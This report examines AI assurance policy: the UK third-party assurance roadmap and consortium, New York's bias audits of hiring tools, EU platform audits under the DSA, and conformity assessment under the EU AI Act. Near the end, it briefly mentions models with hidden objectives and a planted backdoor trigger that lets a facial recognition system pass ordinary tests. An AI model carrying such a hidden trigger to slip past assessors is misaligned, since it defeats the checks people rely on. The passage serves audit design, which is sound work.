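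DSIT promised a plan for third-party assurance by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025 as the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The roadmap sets out actions on professional standards, skills, access to information, and innovation, but none of them requires anyone to buy assurance.

### What the £1 billion counts

The study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. They employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it.

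| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also do other work | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Organisations that use AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

Nearly half of these firms develop AI or check their own use of it, so the £1.01 billion overstates the market for independent assurance. The specialised companies, which are closer to what a hospital would look for, contribute £0.36 billion, and most are small or very small. Even that figure includes advice, training and software tools as well as audits.

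An earlier government study found 17 specialised companies in 2023. DSIT treats the rise to 84 as significant growth, although some of it may come from a difference in how the two studies counted companies.

The UK government's roadmap also counts 161 "UK-based assurance firms" but does not define the group. It attributes the figure to the November 2024 study, but the study's main report does not include it, and no combination of the report's four categories adds up to 161. The figure may leave out foreign companies that sell assurance in the UK, and it is not a reliable count of independent auditors.

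The government's two forecasts for 2035 are £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains the lower one, which the consultancy calculated for DSIT. It assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers remain. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the yearly growth rate *g* has to satisfy

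1.01 × (1 + *g*)^11 = 6.53

which gives growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years. To reach £18.8 billion, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year.

The roadmap's only stated condition for the higher figure is that the UK addresses the barriers to widespread AI adoption, and it does not show the calculation. Using this forecast to support the plan is somewhat circular, because the government wants more assurance in order to encourage AI adoption, but the forecast already depends on that adoption. In a separate paper, the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, put the opportunity at over £18 billion a year by 2030, five years sooner than the roadmap. The gap between the forecasts mainly shows how much they depend on their assumptions.

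### Weak demand

Many potential customers are unfamiliar with some types of AI assurance they could buy. In DSIT's survey, 98% of businesses were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations.

Most customers seek assurance to protect their reputation, according to the economic analysis. This motive can affect the quality of assurance as well as sales, because a company that mainly wants to protect its reputation may settle for a certificate and see little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

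People in the focus groups cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They thought assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a developer seeking a profit. Yet developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers, because they can see how their own models work, which outsiders often can't do.

Frontier Economics identifies four reasons why the market is smaller than it could be: unequal information, benefits to people who do not pay, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failures. The first two apply to the sepsis model. The hospital can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one, so good auditors struggle to charge more. Patients benefit from a thorough audit but do not pay for it, so the supplier will probably buy less checking than patients would want. Frontier Economics suggests five areas for policy, including incentives for companies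 to use assurance. The government adopted others, such as research funding and a consortium, but the 2025 roadmap contains no such incentives.

### Four barriers

The roadmap concentrates on problems that hold back the supply of good third-party assurance:

- Quality: customers cannot tell how good a service is, and the standards for AI systems and for the people who assure them are still developing.
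- Skills: firms struggle to find people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards, and many train auditors in-house because suitable courses are scarce or expensive.
- Information access: companies may withhold what an assessor needs, or not know what to share.
- Innovation: outside firms see little of how developers build new models, investors have weak incentives to fund new methods, and the UK has few forums in which the two sides can do research together.

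The government cites the World Privacy Forum's figure of 38% to show that some assurance tools on the market may do harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figure describes official guidance, not what private firms sell.

The government considered secure computing environments, transparency standards and guidelines on good practice as ways to improve access to information. These could help if a supplier is willing to cooperate but worried about leaks, though they would not help if it refuses.

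### Three routes to better auditors

The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance services. Each of them would put the checks in a different place.

| Route | What it checks | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether an individual has the right skills and, for a register, meets professional standards | Whether the auditor's employer allows enough time, or the client enough access, to do the job properly |
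| Certification of assurance processes | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, follows a standard | Whether it was the right method for this system |
| Accreditation of firms | Whether an organisation can do a stated kind of work competently and impartially | Whether a particular audit was any good |

The government put professionalisation first. Demand for it was already growing, and BCS, the professional body for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. Professionalisation would let customers look for firms that employ qualified people, and it would give newcomers a recognised way into the work. It also seems to suit a field where almost every job is different, because an auditor's skills carry over from a hospital's sepsis model to a bank's chatbot more easily than a fixed procedure would.

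A person earns a professional certificate by developing expertise in a subject, whereas a registration body assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards. Teachers, dentists and lawyers have to meet such standards to practise. The government considered it too early to set up a regulated body for AI assurance, and suggested certifying auditing first because it is a relatively mature specialism. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a standard of competence for the whole profession and also recognises specialisms within it.

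A voluntary register gives customers some information, but its sanction is weak. If the sepsis model's auditor were removed from the register for dishonesty, the auditor could still sell audits to anyone who didn't check it. The pollution auditors in Gujarat are another reason for caution, since they filed false reports despite their qualifications.

Process certification would make services easier to compare, because a certificate could show that different firms did the work in the same way. BSI already tests algorithms and datasets using a set of technical standards, including one on measuring bias, and a process like this could be certified. The government objected mainly to the cost and timing. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the price.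 Small assurance firms might do the same. Methods for auditing AI are also changing quickly, and an official certificate could give the false impression that experts agree on a method.

This objection seems right for new methods, such as searching a language model for hidden objectives, but weaker for established ones. Statisticians already know how to calculate a confidence interval for a bias ratio, so a standard could require every bias audit to report one even before there is agreement on how to audit a frontier model.

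The government thought assurance firms offered too many different services for one set of accreditation requirements to cover, and that there were too few standards to accredit them against. It considered having an accredited certifier certify a firm's management system more feasible in the near term than accrediting the firm itself. UKAS has since accredited several certifiers for AI management systems.

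The plan does not cover certification of AI products. The roadmap says only that the work on assurers would complement a product scheme "should a regime emerge". Certification was probably left out for two practical reasons. Standards for AI systems are still developing, so a certifier would often have nothing settled to test against, and a certificate for version 3.2 of the sepsis model would give the hospital little information about version 3.3. But customers may not notice that products aren't certified. People in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands and kitemarks when they judged a technology, and some of them could easily take "audited by a registered professional" to mean that the product had passed.

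### The consortium

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which BCS leads. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads a separate group that advises the consortium on behalf of companies.

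The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance work requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who commit to it
- requirements on access to information for different kinds of assurance
- recommendations on data standards, and on how the UK's professional standards can fit with those of other countries
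- recommendations on the future of the profession, including whether to use certification or registration and how to treat companies' in-house assessors

The information requirements may be the most useful of these. If the consortium stated that an audit of a clinical model normally needs the training data's sources, the update history and the failed tests, the hospital could put that list in its contract. An auditor could also cite it when a supplier claimed that nobody else had asked for such records.

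The founding members know the field well, but several would gain from new professional schemes. BCS sells qualifications and memberships, BSI sells certification and testing, and UKAS charges the bodies it accredits. BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* notes that its own recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". These interests don't show that the members' advice is wrong. However, no founding member represents patients, consumers or workers.

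On 28 September 2026 techUK held an event in London to review the roadmap's first year. It does not appear to have published what participants concluded, so the best evidence of progress is the announcement it issued beforehand, *One year on* (2026). *One year on* described the code, the skills framework and the information map as "underway". It added that people in the sector had yet to agree on the competencies the work needs, that routes into and through the career were unclear, and that nobody had set up a professional body to write and enforce standards. The organisers planned to test the emerging skills framework against practitioners' experience and to discuss where companies and assessors still disagreed about sharing information.

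In December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* again said that delivery was well under way. The consortium does not seem to have published a finished code or framework yet, but it is not late, because its first year runs until June 2027.

### Where the £11 million went

The roadmap announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new ways of assessing highly capable AI, with the first round of applications due to open in spring 2026. In January 2026, the government announced a £10.5 million investment in a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national institute for measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund.

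Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement website, lists the contract at £10.5 million before VAT, with estimated dates of April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it directly to NPL on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no competition and no reasonable alternative.

If the whole contract counts against the fund, it uses 95% of the money and leaves about £500,000 for everyone else. The government spent roughly that much on an earlier competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid four teams to develop ways of auditing bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. In September 2026 techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so private firms may still receive some of the money, though an assurance company that read the roadmap in 2025 could reasonably have expected a larger share.

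There is a good argument for spending the money this way, because every auditor would benefit from reliable measurement methods but no single firm has much reason to pay for methods its competitors can also use. Under the contract, NPL will research evaluation and performance measures, particularly for highly capable systems. It will also share knowledge across the sector and help companies develop and validate assurance products. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions work on quantifying uncertainty and producing reliable evidence of how systems perform in practice. NPL scheduled the launch event for 10 November 2026.

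The centre could also compare how well different assurance firms assess the same AI system, which Singapore's pilot did not do. Measurement institutes often send the same object to several laboratories and compare the readings. NPL could similarly give several firms an AI system with known faults, then publish how many faults each firm found and how far their results differed. A hospital would learn more about the quality of auditors from this than from any code of ethics. The centre's published aims do not commit it to such a comparison, but they would allow one.

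### What public bodies have to ask of testers

The government is also a large buyer of AI, so it could create demand for good assurance through its own rules. In September 2026 it published the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, guidance for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI systems. It asks them to identify risks, score them, choose how to treat them, and keep reviewing them until they retire the system.

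The toolkit suggests that teams address poor performance by having external experts, independent of the project, attack the system or test it under stress. It suggests that they address bias by having people outside the project team run the tests, which helps to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon something the team has already paid for. These testers could be colleagues from another office in the same department, so the second kind of test need not involve a third party in any of the usual senses.

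Both are examples from a list that the toolkit calls illustrative. Neither is a duty, and neither requires testers to be accredited, appear on a register or disclose who paid them. For poor performance, the same list suggests telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must verify them. A public hospital that did this with the sepsis model would be asking nurses to verify a score that nobody can explain. A warning might be reasonable for a tool that drafts emails, but here it would be a poor substitute for an outside test.

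An outside tester's figures could also correct a weakness in the toolkit's scoring. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. Any probability below 5% gets a likelihood score of 1. A 4% chance of losing £900,000 therefore scores 1 × 4 = 4, while a 30% chance of losing £40,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6, even though the expected loss is £36,000 in the first case and £12,000 in the second. A team can adjust the scores with weights, but it would do better to record the tester's measured failure rate and its uncertainty next to the score.

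### Growth without compulsion

Supporters of the government's approach say that professional standards will give customers confidence, which will help both assurance and AI to grow. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, said at the consortium's launch that people need to trust AI before they can benefit from it. Lara Groves, a co-author of *Going pro?*, said the consortium would give practitioners much-needed support. Peter Thompson, NPL's chief executive, stressed that organisations need consistent and independent tests, not only broad principles. BCS published these statements, and almost all of them come from people whose organisations are delivering the plan.

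The best argument for a voluntary scheme is that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit should contain. The consortium can revise a voluntary code within months, whereas Parliament might take years to correct a bad licensing law. Strict rules could also drive out small firms, which make up most of the market, and leave customers with a few large consultancies. These are reasons to be flexible about methods, but not to let a supplier withhold its failed tests, which an auditor needs to see whatever method the profession eventually prefers.

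Some of the plan's partners want more than it offers. BCS recommends requiring AI practitioners to register professionally, and says that organisations using AI, including the government, should be subject to independent audit. techUK supports the voluntary code, but in its December paper on essential services such as energy and water, it asks for clear responsibility for AI risks, continuous monitoring instead of one-off assessments, and shared expectations from regulators. It also sees procurement as a valuable checkpoint, because most operators of these services buy their AI rather than build it.

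*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) likewise finds that several factors limit both supply and demand. The government's programme mostly addresses supply. For example, a skills framework may give the hospital better auditors to choose from, but it doesn't give the sepsis model's supplier any new reason to hire one.

A private auditor also has no power to make the supplier cooperate. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, says its members can investigate how firms' AI systems operate and hold the firms accountable. An auditor has only the access that a contract provides, and can at most refuse to give an opinion. The hospital has more power, since it can decline to buy the model unless the supplier accepts an audit on stated terms. If a small hospital does this alone, the supplier might sell to someone else. If the government made the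 same terms a condition of purchase across the public sector, few suppliers could afford to lose the business.

In 2024, DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment of how a company manages AI, and hoped to build it into government procurement. This would have let public buyers compare suppliers' answers, but the suppliers would still have been assessing themselves. For now, some of the pressure to buy independent assurance comes from foreign laws. DSIT reports that UK customers increasingly look to the EU's AI Act and New York City's bias audit law when deciding what to buy.

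## What do legally required audits involve, and what have they achieved?

UK customers look to two very different foreign laws. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of hiring tools. The EU's AI Act will require an outside assessment of some high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has already produced two rounds of audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

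| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU | Providers of high-risk systems, though many may assess themselves |
| Criteria | Ratios between groups' selection rates, with no pass mark | The Act's own duties, plus codes of conduct the platform has signed | Requirements on matters such as data, records, accuracy and human oversight |
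| Access | Whatever the employer and the tool's vendor agree to | A legal right to relevant data, premises and answers | Documents first, then data, then the model if nothing else will do |
| Who pays | The employer | The platform | The provider |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | The report, without confidential parts | Usually a mark or a register entry, not the assessor's report |

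In nearly every case, the company being audited chooses its auditor, so these laws leave in place the pressure that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

### New York's impact ratio

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year, and the employer has posted a summary of the results and told candidates that the tool will assess them.

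The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so the recruitment tool that put forward 30% of men and 22.5% of women would have ratios of 1 and 0.75. Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule of thumb or any other threshold. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

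An auditor can calculate this ratio without knowing how the tool works, but the ratio can miss serious differences even when the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43, but the audit does not have to report it.

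Merging data can also hide a difference. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between the ratio for one position and for many positions together, and that its worked example appears to merge data even across employers. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for another. The ratio for each job is 0.5. When the data are merged, the tool has selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.

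The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can ignore age and disability. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool chooses people well. A tool that picked candidates at random would get nearly perfect ratios in a large sample.

### Why a missing audit may be legal

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents the law requires. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

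Outsiders do not know which of these employers the law applies to, so the study cannot show that about 95% of them broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not. The compliance rate could be as high as 100% if only 14 of the 267 employers used a tool in one of these ways, but it would be 10% if 140 did.

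Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law's scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
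- It has published the documents where people cannot easily find them.

Some, but not all, of these would be violations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

An employer with a bad result may also have a financial reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could cost more, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

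New York employers' incentive to hide the results of bias tests may have grown stronger. In December 2025, the state amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. Connecticut's new rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, instead give employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results. The rules do not require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

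### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, most of them about their own work under the law. They sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole market. Still, most of the interviewees who earned money from the law considered it well-intentioned but ineffective, and they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

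Auditors often had trouble getting access to data. The law places duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the data, and the auditor has no legal right to it. Vendors worried about trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked the auditor's access. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what was needed for the audit.

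Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose data. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city's guidance included almost nothing on sampling. Some auditors inferred applicants' race or gender from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

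The interviewees also disagreed on who could be an auditor. The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. Some interviewees thought they could audit a company and also advise it on reducing bias, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. In a few early audits, another department of the same employer did the work, on the theory that this made the audit independent. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers of AI management systems from advising the companies they audit or auditing their own employer, but New York's bias auditors need no accreditation.

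### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer than the students had. The city keeps no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions.

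In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, who had 13 distinct reports, found only nine such ratios out of 386. These results are less contradictory than they look. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 9/386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the probability of at least one low ratio would be

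1 − (377/386)^23 ≈ 42%

An employer can therefore have mostly good ratios and still have one that needs investigating. Such a ratio can also go unreported, because the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This mostly affects Indigenous applicants.

A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several of them the unknown applicants outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

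*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

If 20 of a group's 50 known applicants are selected, its known selection rate is 40%. If the most selected group has a rate of 45%, the ratio reported in the audit is 0.89. If another 50 applicants of unknown race or sex all belonged to the first group, its true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and its ratio from 0.44 to 1.56. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the researchers' analysis could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same racial and sexual mix as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. An auditor can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without collecting the missing information.

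About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In some of them, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unlikely to favor any group, so such an audit cannot show whether the tool itself discriminates. Some companies still made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

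### When the state checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the best account of the review's design. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

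The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, and called the city's 311 information line pretending to have complaints about hiring tools. They also repeated the department's check of 32 companies.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of test calls never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken it. The department had received very few complaints, but that is hardly evidence that employers were complying, since many callers may not have got through. Applicants would also rarely know that they had grounds to complain, because they cannot see how an employer weighs a tool's output.

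The check of the 32 companies is more worrying, because the department had found one problem and the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers published the results. The department had taken the companies' names from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore covered the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

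The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes the law allows such investigations but the department rarely conducts them.

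The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. In October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology. If the new staff ask employers how they weigh their tools' outputs, the department could find out how many employers need an audit, which no outside researcher has been able to do.

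### Auditing the largest platforms

Under Article 37 of the DSA, a very large platform or search engine must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include handling complaints, protecting children and reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. Zornetta (2026) treats the auditor as one layer of a wider transparency system, responsible for verifying what platforms disclose.

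The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, must not sell it any in the 12 months after it, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on the result. These rules are stricter than New York's, but the platform still chooses its auditor.

The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two levels that accountants use. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it.

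Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, 2026). The platforms had hired the auditors, who were evidently still willing to report some failures. However, each audit covers dozens of duties, so an auditor could report a minor failure, such as a flawed complaints form, and approve everything more important.

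The treatment of recommender systems is a reason to suspect that this happened. These algorithms decide which posts, videos or products each user sees, and are among the hardest parts of a platform to explain. Article 27 requires a platform to set out the main parameters its recommender uses. Article 38 requires it to offer at least one version that does not use profiling, meaning that it does not rely on personal data about the user's behaviour or interests.

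One auditor might check compliance with Article 38 by confirming that the setting exists. Another might create accounts with very different viewing histories, switch the setting on for all of them, and see whether their feeds still differ. Both could report that the platform complies, but only the second would have tested the algorithm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that auditors and platforms took different approaches to these two articles in the first round. It also criticised how little they disclosed about their data, metrics and methods. It argues that without common standards, the result depends on which firm does the audit and how that firm defines the key terms.

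The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reaches a similar conclusion based on a reading of most of the reports. It criticises auditors for leaving unjustified gaps in coverage and for being reluctant to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, particularly those that recommenders create. It also notes that platforms set some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. This makes reasonable assurance much less useful, because users may not understand why they are shown particular content even when an auditor is almost certain that the platform meets its own definition of a clear explanation.

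The second round of reports appeared in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. The comparison can show which duties auditors most often find fault with platforms for neglecting, but a platform with fewer negative conclusions may have had a less demanding audit. KPMG is itself an audit firm, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge these audits.

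The first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), FTI Consulting, was more critical than the auditors of other platforms, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) presents the change as X's way of responding to the criticism instead of acting on FTI's recommendations. The timing fits that reading, but companies also change auditors because of price or workload. The case does show that a platform can replace a critical auditor without breaking Article 37. Requiring the platform to publish its reasons, along with any objection from the outgoing firm, would at least make such a replacement more awkward.

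The Commission fined X €120 million in 2025, its first major fine under the Act, and obtained binding commitments from TikTok, as Gjorgjiev reports. It had opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before the first audits existed, so the audit regime had little to do with starting the case. Auditors' findings might still help the Commission decide what to investigate next, though DSA Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes them.

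### Who needs an assessor under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before its provider can sell it. The kind of system determines whether a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the work, must carry out the assessment.

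| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, education, credit, migration and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need third-party assessment, such as many medical devices | The body that assesses the product, which also checks the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |

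A hiring tool that needs an independent audit in New York will need none in the EU. Its provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU law. The EU AI Act's preamble defends this as a starting point because existing certifiers have experience of product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. That description of the certifiers is fair, but self-assessment leaves job applicants relying on the word of the company that sells the tool. Employers can at least tell whether the tool was independently assessed, because the CE mark is then followed by the identification number of the assessor, called a notified body.

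The rule for biometrics depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised as a way to meet the Act's requirements. The provider of a biometric system must use a notified body as long as no such standard exists and the Commission has not issued its own specifications. A provider that follows all of a suitable standard can choose to assess its own system, so better standards could lead to fewer independent assessments. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

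The hospital's sepsis model would normally count as a medical device, so the EU's medical-device rules would already require a notified body to assess it. The AI Act adds checks on the model and its data to that assessment.

### From documents to the trained model

Annex VII of the Act sets out how much a notified body may see. Access increases in stages:

1. The provider submits its technical documents and a description of its quality management system, which the notified body examines.
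2. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system. It may have to use a remote connection with security safeguards.
3. The notified body can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.
4. The notified body can examine the trained model, including its parameters, if this is necessary to judge conformity. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking, and must give reasons for its request.

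The second stage may be the most useful for the sepsis model, because the notified body could check whether the training data included any of the test patients. New York's auditors have no comparable right to see training data.

Treating the model's internals as a last resort is also sensible. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, a well-chosen set of prompts revealed more hidden behaviour than most tools for looking inside the model. But the condition is a problem when ordinary tests miss a fault. If someone had planted a secret trigger that made a facial recognition system ignore anyone wearing a certain badge, the system would pass the ordinary tests, and the notified body would have no obvious grounds for asking to examine the model's internals.

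A certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone system and up to five for a product, and the provider can renew it after a new assessment. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and must approve any change that could affect the system's compliance. The certificate period is much too long for the hospital to go without its own monitoring.

### Waiting for standards and assessors

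These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before the deadline. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

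The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the burden on companies was heavier than expected partly because standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up systems of governance and conformity assessment. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered providers' quality management. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that postponing the requirements should give companies access to standards and guidelines before they have to comply. Without them, providers and their assessors have to decide for themselves what level of accuracy is sufficient.

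Assessors are also in short supply. A member state cannot designate a notified body until it has an authority to do so. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, but a week before the deadline most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some were still late in appointing the authorities for AI in medical devices. These delays could hold up the sepsis model even if it met every requirement.

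It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act so far. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* calls the German testing company DEKRA the first officially accredited body for auditing high-risk biometric systems. But DEKRA can act as a notified body for these systems only after a national authority has designated it and notified the Commission. A provider should check NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, for that designation rather than rely on a press announcement.

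The delay gives companies more time to prepare and to release systems before the rules apply. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. If a vendor started selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, the new duties might not apply to the tool for years.

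### Criteria, access and enforcement

New York's experience shows that precise criteria don't guarantee consistent audits. The city's formula divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed contained at least one ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If auditors can't apply a formula this simple consistently, they will find it much harder to agree on whether a platform has reduced a systemic risk, or whether a provider's training data are good enough. Regulators need to publish worked examples and check some of the calculations, as well as write the rule.

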